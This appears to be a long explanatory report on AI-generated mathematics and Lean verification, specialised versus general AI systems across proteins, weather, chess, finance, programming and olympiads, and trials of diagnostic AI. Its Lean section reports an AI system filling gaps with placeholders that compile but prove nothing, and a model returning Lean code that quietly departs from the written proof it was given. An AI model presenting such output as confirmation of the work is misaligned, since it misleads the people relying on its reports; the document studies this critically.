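A proof in Lean is computer code that states a theorem formally and then gives the steps that prove it. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from definitions, basic axioms or earlier results. If a step doesn't follow, the code won't compile. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

A successful check leaves far less to take on trust, but readers still need to look at:

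- **The statement.** Lean confirms only the theorem as written in the code. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who forgets this can prove something quite different from what they meant.
- **The assumptions.** An author can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry", add an axiom, or list an unproved claim among the theorem's conditions.
- **The written paper.** The code may prove the theorem in a different way from the paper that accompanies it.

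In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to translate the disproof into Lean. In one, an automated system filled in missing mathematics with placeholders that compiled but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the proof only by assuming two deep theorems that nobody had yet written in Lean. Mathematicians had long accepted both theorems, so the result isn't in much doubt, but Lean hadn't checked the whole proof.

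In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes code compiled as expected and that the consensus among mathematicians seemed to be that the proof is correct.

### The paper and the code don't match

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. Their study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, was led from the University of Cambridge and published online on 6 October.

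They illustrate the problem with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned code that compiled. The code proved the theorem, but a reader could have wrongly taken it as confirmation of the written proof.

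In the Navier-Stokes paper, one lemma limits how sharply the solution of an equation can vary, given how sharply its input varies. Controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of the input in the paper but m + 5 in the Lean code, because the code sums a different infinite series. Lean has therefore confirmed only a weaker version of the lemma. This probably makes no difference to the theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

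The paper's proof and the Lean proof differ more in a step that limits the effect of pressure. The paper relies on a theorem from an earlier work, while the Lean proof uses a different argument instead and reaches a different limit.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. An AI that has to produce working Lean code can keep revising its attempt until the code compiles. The code doesn't have to follow the written argument to compile, and if that argument contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

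The study doesn't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it concedes the main point, which is that people who study the paper aren't reading the proof that Lean checked. The paper therefore needs the same careful review as any other.

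Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a perfectly faithful translator is impossible in general, because resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Like Yampolskiy's counting argument about explanations, this applies to all possible cases taken together, so it may still be possible to translate a particular paper faithfully. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra where to look, it identified each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, though they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

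### Why the proof was hard to understand

Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but that "the paper is not written for humans".

There is little sign that experts struggled with the concepts in the proof, as they should have if it were an early case of the incomprehensible AI that Vinge and Yampolskiy expected. Lei and Ren relate its main techniques to existing human work. For example, Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had already used oscillations to produce a required average stress in a fluid. Constantin and colleagues understood the flow's design well enough to prove a new theorem about it within weeks. They took the flow's properties from the manuscript and didn't claim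 to have verified the proof, so their work doesn't show that they understood every step.

Poor exposition explains much more. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't say which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas fit together. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician working on closely related problems, called it "terribly written". He said much the same of his own papers, which he had written with a lot of help from AI and published in a hurry, so haste may be as much to blame as AI authorship.

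Length is a weaker explanation. Lei and Ren's two papers, which they present as a "readable and accessible" account, run to at least 281 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's original. If they are right, the original was too compressed for most readers. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they added a simpler model of the flow's core to explain why the construction works and cut some intermediate steps from the corrections.

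The mathematicians who spoke to NPR had also had only two weeks with the proof. Experts have often needed years to absorb major proofs by people:

| Proof | Approximate length | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Andrew Wiles) | 130 pages, including a paper with Richard Taylor | Announced in 1993; Wiles and Taylor repaired a gap in 1994 and published in 1995 |
| Poincaré conjecture (Grigori Perelman) | 70 pages | Posted in 2002 and 2003; other mathematicians completed detailed accounts in 2006 |
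| Kepler conjecture (Thomas Hales) | 250 pages plus computer calculations | Announced in 1998; published in 2005; formally checked by 2014 |
| abc conjecture (Shinichi Mochizuki) | More than 500 pages | Posted in 2012; most experts still don't accept it |
| Navier-Stokes blow-up (OpenAI) | 166 pages | Announced in September 2026; Lei and Ren finished their account in November |

Two months is very quick by these standards, though the comparison slightly favors the AI proof. Perelman's readers had to find out whether he was right while they learned his ideas, whereas Lean had already removed most of the risk that the proof Lei and Ren were studying was wrong. An account by two specialists also doesn't mean that the whole field has absorbed the proof, but others are already using it. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (November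 2026) examines whether conditions for a smooth flow are consistent with the forced blow-up.

The Erdős result was easier to understand. Park reports that nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a verified and rewritten version of the proof on the day OpenAI announced it. They presumably had the proof in advance. The main difference from September may have been that OpenAI involved people before the announcement who could explain the result.

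People still can't follow how the system found the Navier-Stokes proof. NPR puts the agents' output at about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. One person reading at a normal speed would need more than 700 years without a break to get through it. Checking the proof doesn't require reading all this, just as checking Frank Nelson Cole's factors doesn't require repeating the Sundays he spent finding them. But mathematicians often learn from failed attempts too, and most of those are in the output that nobody will read.

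### How much of the result was the system's own?

OpenAI's staff chose the problem and managed the search. According to OpenAI, they first had agents work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, then moved them to Navier-Stokes and gave them a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. OpenAI announced its own Euler proof at the same time as the Navier-Stokes one. The staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex tool to collect the best ideas from each, and gave those ideas back to the groups, including the one that succeeded.

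The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. NPR estimates that the computing for Navier-Stokes would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. The agents seem to have supplied the mathematics, but they had far more resources and more direction than "an AI solved it" suggests.

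It is harder to tell whether they also benefited from unpublished human work. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had been using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot, to look for blow-ups. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that they proved one for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI says it started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster believes that the rumours were about his project and that OpenAI or its agents knew more about his approach than the company has admitted. He also says OpenAI offered to let him write the paper on the full result, but without Alpöge as a co-author.

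OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. Sébastien Bubeck, who led its effort, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

Understanding AI reports that both teams took the same broad approach, one that Buckmaster said "almost nobody" else was working on. But Lei and Ren describe important differences. Alpöge and Buckmaster build up finer and finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow they have already constructed. OpenAI's proof uses its pulses to supply momentum that a collapsing flow lacks. These differences make it less likely that the agents copied a finished argument. The agents could still have received a useful hint, which can be as little as hearing that a famous problem is within reach.

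The episode is a poor test of AI against unaided people, because the closest human competitors were using AI themselves and were not far behind. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier-Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI's system took days to produce a proof that no person had found, which puts it at or above the level of leading experts at that task. But it was well below that level at explaining the proof and showing other mathematicians what they could use from it.

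Mathematicians also worry about how the race will affect their field. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard and Hairer, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to The Free Press Journal, Terence Tao warned that using famous problems as AI benchmarks could discourage people from sharing early ideas. Less sharing would also leave future AI systems with less human work to learn from. OpenAI responded by creating an independent advisory group that includes Hairer, but said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues new results.

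### The October claims

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports "over 700 pages" covering 372 problems, but that would be about a page per manuscript, so Engadget probably confused pages with papers.

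OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October:

- **The Kakeya conjecture.** Imagine thin tubes pointing in every direction and overlapping as much as possible. The conjecture implies that making the tubes thinner reduces their total volume only very slowly. In three dimensions, if the set's "Minkowski dimension" were 2.5 instead of 3, tubes 100 times thinner could take up a tenth of the volume. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) describes how Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl ruled this out in three dimensions. OpenAI says its model has now proved the conjecture in every dimension, as a consequence of a result about how waves spread.
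- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).** In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. With 100 values there are 2^100 combinations. The hypothesis says that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of values. OpenAI claims to have found a method that grows more slowly, which would make the hypothesis false. Such a method could still be too slow to use.
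- **Yang-Mills theory.** This framework underlies physicists' account of the forces inside atomic nuclei. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, known as the mass gap. OpenAI claims to have proved that certain theories of this kind exist, including the theory of quarks and gluons. The announcement, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*, doesn't mention the mass gap.

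If correct, the ETH claim is the most surprising of the three, because computer scientists widely believed the hypothesis and hundreds of papers depend on it. It is also one of the easier claims to check. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI published a Lean proof and that a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams would verify and explain the work. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, so they should be good judges of whether the formal statement matches it.

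Using chosen experts in this way should produce better explanations than the September paper did. But OpenAI's advisory group recommended against giving selected people early access, because it is unfair to everyone else and lets a company benefit from the experts' reputations. The group wanted AI companies to publish results openly with Lean proofs, pay experts to analyse them and reveal how they chose the problems. This matters because hundreds of successes give little idea of a system's reliability unless people know how many problems it attempted. On Navier-Stokes alone, OpenAI ran thousands of agents and needed only one group to succeed.

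The Yang-Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI let a committee of five physicists led by David Gross decide when to release it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before publishing it. According to Hindustan Times, the proof was still unreleased in early November, so other mathematicians could not check the argument or find out exactly what theorem it is meant to prove.

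## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

Specialised systems lead at predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather and playing chess. General models have overtaken specialised ones at analysing financial text, competitive programming and olympiad mathematics. Few of these comparisons are fair, because the general model was usually newer and used more computing power. But specialised systems seem to keep their lead in fields where the important data aren't ordinary text, or where the developers of general models haven't tried very hard.

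People use the word "specialised" for three different things:

- **A system trained from scratch for one field.** AlphaFold is an example. It knows about proteins and nothing else.
- **A general model tuned for a field.** Developers take a model that can already read and reason, and train it further on, say, medical questions.
- **A general model in a purpose-built workflow.** The model itself doesn't change. Programmers surround it with extra steps, such as generating many answers and testing each one. Microsoft's diagnostic system was of this kind.

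Tuned models and workflows need a general model underneath, so their successes are poor evidence that anyone could do without general models.

### Proteins and weather

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so no program can have trained on the answers. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method, according to Jumper and colleagues' 2021 paper in *Nature*.

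If two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other as the protein evolves. AlphaFold's designers built it to look for such pairs by comparing related proteins from many species. AlphaFold also learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had placed in a public database.

In the 2020 CASP contest for predicting protein structures, AlphaFold competed against other protein programs, so the contest didn't test a specialised system against a general one. A general model asked to predict a protein's structure today would probably do best by running AlphaFold.

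The evidence on weather has the same limitation. Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from 39 years of past weather. Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height several days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

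GraphCast was compared with a physics-based weather model that was at least as specialised, and GraphCast itself depends on such models. It learned from reconstructed historical records, in which a physics model fills the gaps between observations. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather that a physics model helped to produce.

Both fields have a large archive of precise measurements and a clear measure of error to reduce. Very little of that data appears in the books and web pages that language models learn from. Some breadth within such a field can still be useful. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on many kinds of weather and climate data, then tuned it for separate tasks, including forecasting air pollution and ocean waves.

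### Chess engines and frontier models

Chess allows a more direct comparison because a chess engine and a chatbot can play the same game. Stockfish's rating has passed 3,700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. Google accepts in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful tournament between general models. Eleven models, chosen in February 2026, each played 40 games against every other model. A model received the position and the earlier moves as text, with no list of legal moves and no tools. If it proposed an illegal move, it had three more attempts before it lost the game.

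Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1,325, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came fourth with 933. The researchers set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero, so the ratings measure only how far each model was above DeepSeek and aren't on the human scale.

Weaker models often lost track of the board and proposed illegal moves. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game and often more than ten. Most of their errors came after the opening, probably because the models had memorised standard openings. A common mistake was to propose a move that left the king in check. An engine can't do this, because its programmers have built in the rules. But the Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so illegal moves explain very little of the gap between them and Stockfish.

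Other tests give a rough idea of how these models compare with people, though the results vary a lot. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is 611. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. But a leaderboard reported in April by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest* gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 1,869, which would make it a good club player. The tests used different models, instructions and opponents, so their ratings can't be compared directly.

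Stockfish is much stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro at chess, whichever test is right. Even if the leaderboard had underrated Gemini by 1,000 points, its expected score under the Elo formula would be less than one point in 100 games against an engine rated 3,700.

The general models' weakness doesn't seem to come from the type of network they use, because a language model can play excellent chess if its training concentrates on chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a model from the Llama family, which Meta developed for general language tasks, on chess. The model's estimated rating was 2,630, which would put it above most human grandmasters. It won or drew more than half of its games against a version of Stockfish set to play at about 2,500.

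In October 2026, researchers at Princeton University released Queen, a chess model that combines the two approaches. Inside it, a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero reads the board. A small language model takes what that network has worked out, chooses a move and writes down reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) gives ratings for Queen and for its two parts:

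| System | Kind | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network alone | trained for chess | 2,987 |
| Queen | language model with the Leela network inside | 2,697 |
| Queen's language model alone | small language model without the engine network | 514 |

Nearly all of Queen's strength comes from the engine. By the Elo formula, Queen would score about 16 points in 100 games against its own Leela network, so users give up some playing strength to get an explanation in words. The figure of 514 may understate how well small language models play in general, because a model that has learned to rely on an engine could play worse without it than a model that never had one.

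### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

General models have done much better in fields that consist mainly of text. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable values in its network). Bloomberg had trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month.

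Later that year, Li and colleagues compared the two on public tests of financial language. One test consists of a series of questions about a company's report, many of which need arithmetic on figures from its tables. GPT-4 answered about 76 percent correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 percent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places.

Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for BloombergGPT. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, which could have included some of the test material. Answering questions about a company report also requires reading and arithmetic, which GPT-4 had learned from much more than finance. The comparison shows that a company with Bloomberg's data and a budget for more than a million hours of processor time could still fall behind a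 general product almost at once. Given GPT-4's other advantages, it doesn't show that financial text was useless to BloombergGPT.

### Competitive programming

OpenAI compared its specialised and general systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering. It then made a specialised version, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on difficult programming problems and adding a workflow for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students.

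The workflow had several steps:

1. Split each problem into the parts that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run the programs on them and group together those that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

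OpenAI then tested an early version of its next general model, o3, which had no such hand-written strategy. On problems from the contest website CodeForces, the ratings were:

| System | What OpenAI had added | Rating | Percentile of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | nothing specific to contests | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | training on programming problems | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi | a filter that rejects programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
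| o1-ioi | the full workflow | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | more general training, no contest workflow | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, 134 from the extra training and 407 from the workflow. The next general model was rated 510 points higher than the specialised system.

At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The system had written many good programs but often failed to select them for submission. A later version of o3 scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI used it to generate about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate.

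During training, o3 learned to do part of what the workflow did. For some problems, it writes a second program that is slow but easy to get right, then checks that the fast program gives the same answers, a strategy nobody had written for it.

The comparison still has weaknesses. OpenAI trained o3 later than o1 and with much more computing power. It entered o1-ioi in the live contest but tested o3 afterwards, although it says that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search found no leaked problems. OpenAI also doesn't say how much of o3's training was in programming, so the "general" model may have had more programming practice than the specialised one.

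The comparison did not include o3 with its own contest training and workflow, so the results show that a new general model beat an older specialised system, but not that specialisation had stopped helping. Later work suggests that specialisation still helped, at least for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks them. With this workflow, the general model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI. Anyone can download that model, so the workflow gave the public a result that had previously required a company's private system.

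### The Mathematical Olympiad

In mathematics, DeepMind also moved from specialised systems to a general one. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it used AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general model given extra time to reason, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, a gold-medal score.

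The conditions were also closer to those of the contest in 2025:

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Form of the problems | experts translated them into formal language | ordinary English |
| Time | up to three days for some problems | the contest's 4.5-hour limit |
| Proofs | AlphaProof's were in Lean | ordinary mathematical writing |

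The two systems faced different problems, so the seven-point difference doesn't measure how much better Deep Think was. They also weren't purely specialised or purely general, since AlphaProof contained a language model and DeepMind prepared Deep Think with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems. But a system like Deep Think, which reads the question itself and finishes within the time limit, is much more useful to most people. AlphaProof's advantage was that a computer could check every step of its proofs, while Deep Think's needed expert markers.

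### Small models and "domain-specific superintelligence"

Some researchers think small specialised models could outperform the largest general ones. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025), Dedhia, Kansal and Jha of Princeton teach a model the basic facts of a field and then how to combine them. They tested this approach in medicine.

They started with a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which each fact links two things. A chain of links can support a longer inference. For example, diabetes can lead to kidney disease, and kidney disease can cause anaemia, so a diabetic patient may become anaemic. Dedhia and colleagues turned such chains into lessons:

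1. A program picked a chain of one to three links from a medical graph that experts had compiled.
2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the chain into a short description of a patient and a multiple-choice question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the chain, wrote out the reasoning that leads to the answer.
4. Two language models checked the result, and the researchers kept it only if both approved.

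This produced 24,000 questions. The researchers used them to tune QwQ-32B, an open general model with 32 billion parameters, and called the result QwQ-Med-3. The training took about 20 hours on eight processors.

ICD-Bench, a new benchmark made to test QwQ-Med-3, has 3,675 questions about 15 categories of disease. QwQ-Med-3 beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. Its advantage was larger for less common conditions, such as congenital abnormalities, than for cancer or heart disease, which appear more often in general models' training data.

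The test strongly favoured QwQ-Med-3. The test questions came from the same graph as the training questions, and the researchers produced them in nearly the same way. They excluded any training question with the same chain as a test question, but allowed those that shared only some links. QwQ-Med-3 could also take a majority vote over several attempts, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt each.

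The study also reports that tuning helped most on the hardest questions. But the researchers defined a hard question as one that the original QwQ usually got wrong, so much of the gap between the original and tuned models on those questions follows from the definition.

One published example shows why the questions needed a medical check. The chain behind it ends with nitric oxide as a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs, but nitric oxide isn't among the four options. The highlighted answer is sildenafil, a drug that acts on the same biological pathway. That answer may be defensible, but it came from a language model rather than directly from the expert-made graph.

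Existing medical exams provide a fairer test, because Dedhia and colleagues didn't write them. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after tuning:

| Exam | Before, one attempt | After, one attempt | Before, with voting | After, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.6 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 71.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MedMCQA | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
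| MMLU, medical part | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

The average gain is about one percentage point with a single attempt and 0.4 points with voting. Tuning lowered the model's score on MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. Dedhia and colleagues reply that these exams mainly test recall of facts, while their method teaches reasoning. They may be right, but the main evidence for better reasoning comes from their own benchmark.

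Dedhia and colleagues define superintelligence in a field as outperforming its best human experts, but they compared their model, QwQ-Med-3, only with other models. They also didn't test open-ended questions or fields without a reliable knowledge graph, such as law and banking. They describe the model as a step towards medical superintelligence, but even that seems too strong a claim for a gain of about one point on outside exams.

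In other fields, the hardest part may be building the graph. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), which develops the same idea, reports that language models still don't extract such facts reliably enough for rigorous specialist use. It proposes a separate system called GraphMERT to build graphs from a field's texts.

### What predicts which kind wins

A clear score helps any system that trains against it, so it doesn't by itself favour specialised systems. Chess engines improved because every game has a clear result, and o3 could likewise test its programs. Developers of general models now train them heavily on programming and mathematics.

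The form of the data seems to matter more. A general model has been trained on much of what people have written about finance, programming and medicine, so a specialised model in those fields has to add something new. The general model has been trained on far fewer measurements of the upper atmosphere. Chess is in between, because people can write its moves as text, but the web contains far fewer good games than an engine can generate by playing itself.

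This may also explain why tuning had such different effects, since it should help most in fields where the original model has learned least. *ChessArena* tuned Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on chess and brought its performance close to that of much larger models. QwQ already did well on medical exams and gained little from tuning.

General models can also perform unevenly across similar fields. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models play poker, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the chess winner, lost money overall. GPT-5.2, which had come fourth at chess, won the most. A company that wants to use a general model for one job should therefore test it on that job rather than rely on its results on a task that looks related.

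A fair comparison would test one general model alone, after tuning, and in a purpose-built workflow, with the same amount of computing each time. It could also include a system trained from scratch on the same budget. The test questions would need to be newer than all the training data, as they are at CASP, and come from people who hadn't built any of the systems. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

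Users may not have to choose between general and specialised systems, because a general model can call a specialised one. Game Arena banned such tools to measure how well the models play chess on their own, but a person who wants the best move can let a chatbot run Stockfish. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect people to combine specialists for jobs that need several, though they want engineers to design how the specialists work together.

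The duration of a specialised system's lead matters as much as its size. BloombergGPT had strong competition from the month it appeared, and OpenAI reported that o3 had overtaken o1-ioi within months of the 2024 contest. AlphaFold faced no comparable competition from chatbots. In fields where general models are improving quickly, a short tuning run like the one for QwQ-Med-3 is a safer investment than training from scratch, because developers can repeat it whenever a better general model comes out.

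## Trials and field studies in professional work

Since 2025, AI systems have matched or beaten professionals in many controlled tests, from diagnosing rare diseases to changing people's minds about politics. Only a few studies have measured the final results of the work, and they found much smaller gains. In a Kenyan trial with more than 9,000 patients, an AI adviser improved clinicians' notes but had no clear effect on how many treatments failed. Programmers with the latest AI tools recorded almost three times as many changes to their code but released only 30 percent more software.

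An expert-level test score is weak evidence that an AI system will do expert-level work, because tests leave out much of the job and the people and procedures around a system often limit what it can add.

### When experts write the answer key

Experts usually have to mark tests of professional skill, which makes it hard to show that a system is better than they are. Suppose a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time writes the answer key for 100 X-rays, each of which either shows a fracture or doesn't. A perfect system would score only 90, because the key is wrong on ten. A second doctor who is equally good, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first doctor's, would score about 82. A system that had learned to copy the first doctor, mistakes included, would score 100 and appear better than the perfect system.

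If three such doctors vote on each X-ray, the answer key will be right about 97 percent of the time, so a perfect system would score only about 97 percent. This assumes the doctors' mistakes are independent, but doctors who learned from the same textbooks probably make many of the same mistakes.

Some fields have a measure that doesn't depend on expert opinion. A biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer, and running a program shows whether it crashes. In other fields, such as legal writing, the best available method is often to ask experts which of two pieces of work is better, without telling them who produced each. This method can reveal a system that is somewhat better than the judges, since people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. But judges may also prefer a piece because it is longer or better presented.

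Outside measures have a drawback too, because they depend on much more than the quality of the work. For example, many patients recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and even a correct diagnosis doesn't save every patient.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's "medical superintelligence" announcement of June 2025 was about MAI-DxO, a workflow for diagnosing difficult cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers and test results, and makes up a plausible result for any test the patient never had. Another model marks the final diagnosis.

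MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks for errors.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
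| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases, so including the older ones didn't favour them. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training had ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

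The answer key is fairly sound too, because it comes from the published cases and not from the doctors in the study. The automated marker was o3, the same model that MAI-DxO used, which could have been a weakness. But when Microsoft's own doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on only five, and in four of those o3 had been too strict.

The comparison was much less fair to the doctors. Nori and colleagues banned search engines, online references and AI tools because the doctors could have found the cases and their answers online. All 21 doctors were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best of them got 41 percent right.

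*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026. According to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal cases correctly and the doctors 36.1 percent. Inc. Russia reports that these doctors could use reference materials. That may explain much of the rise in the doctors' accuracy from 20 to 36 percent, though the two groups of doctors might have differed in other ways. The doctors still worked without colleagues, and the study again included no specialists.

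The new version added 325 cases from an emergency department, which are closer to everyday medicine. The doctors got 46.8 percent of these right and MAI-DxO got 80.3 percent. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but on the emergency cases it was about 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors.

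Most of this skill comes from the general model inside MAI-DxO. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9 percent on the journal cases. Microsoft's workflow added about four points and cut the cost per case by about $3,000. It raised GPT-5.5's score more, from 72 to almost 87 percent, but made no clear difference for either model on the emergency cases.

None of the 304 journal patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. A system could do very well on the journal cases and still be wrong most of the times it reports a rare disease in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and the system detects nine of them but wrongly diagnoses 5 percent of the others. It would report the disease in about 59 people, about 50 of whom don't have it.

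### Real patients in Boston

A smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI system with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. It recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE, which is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions for taking a medical history but no extra medical training.

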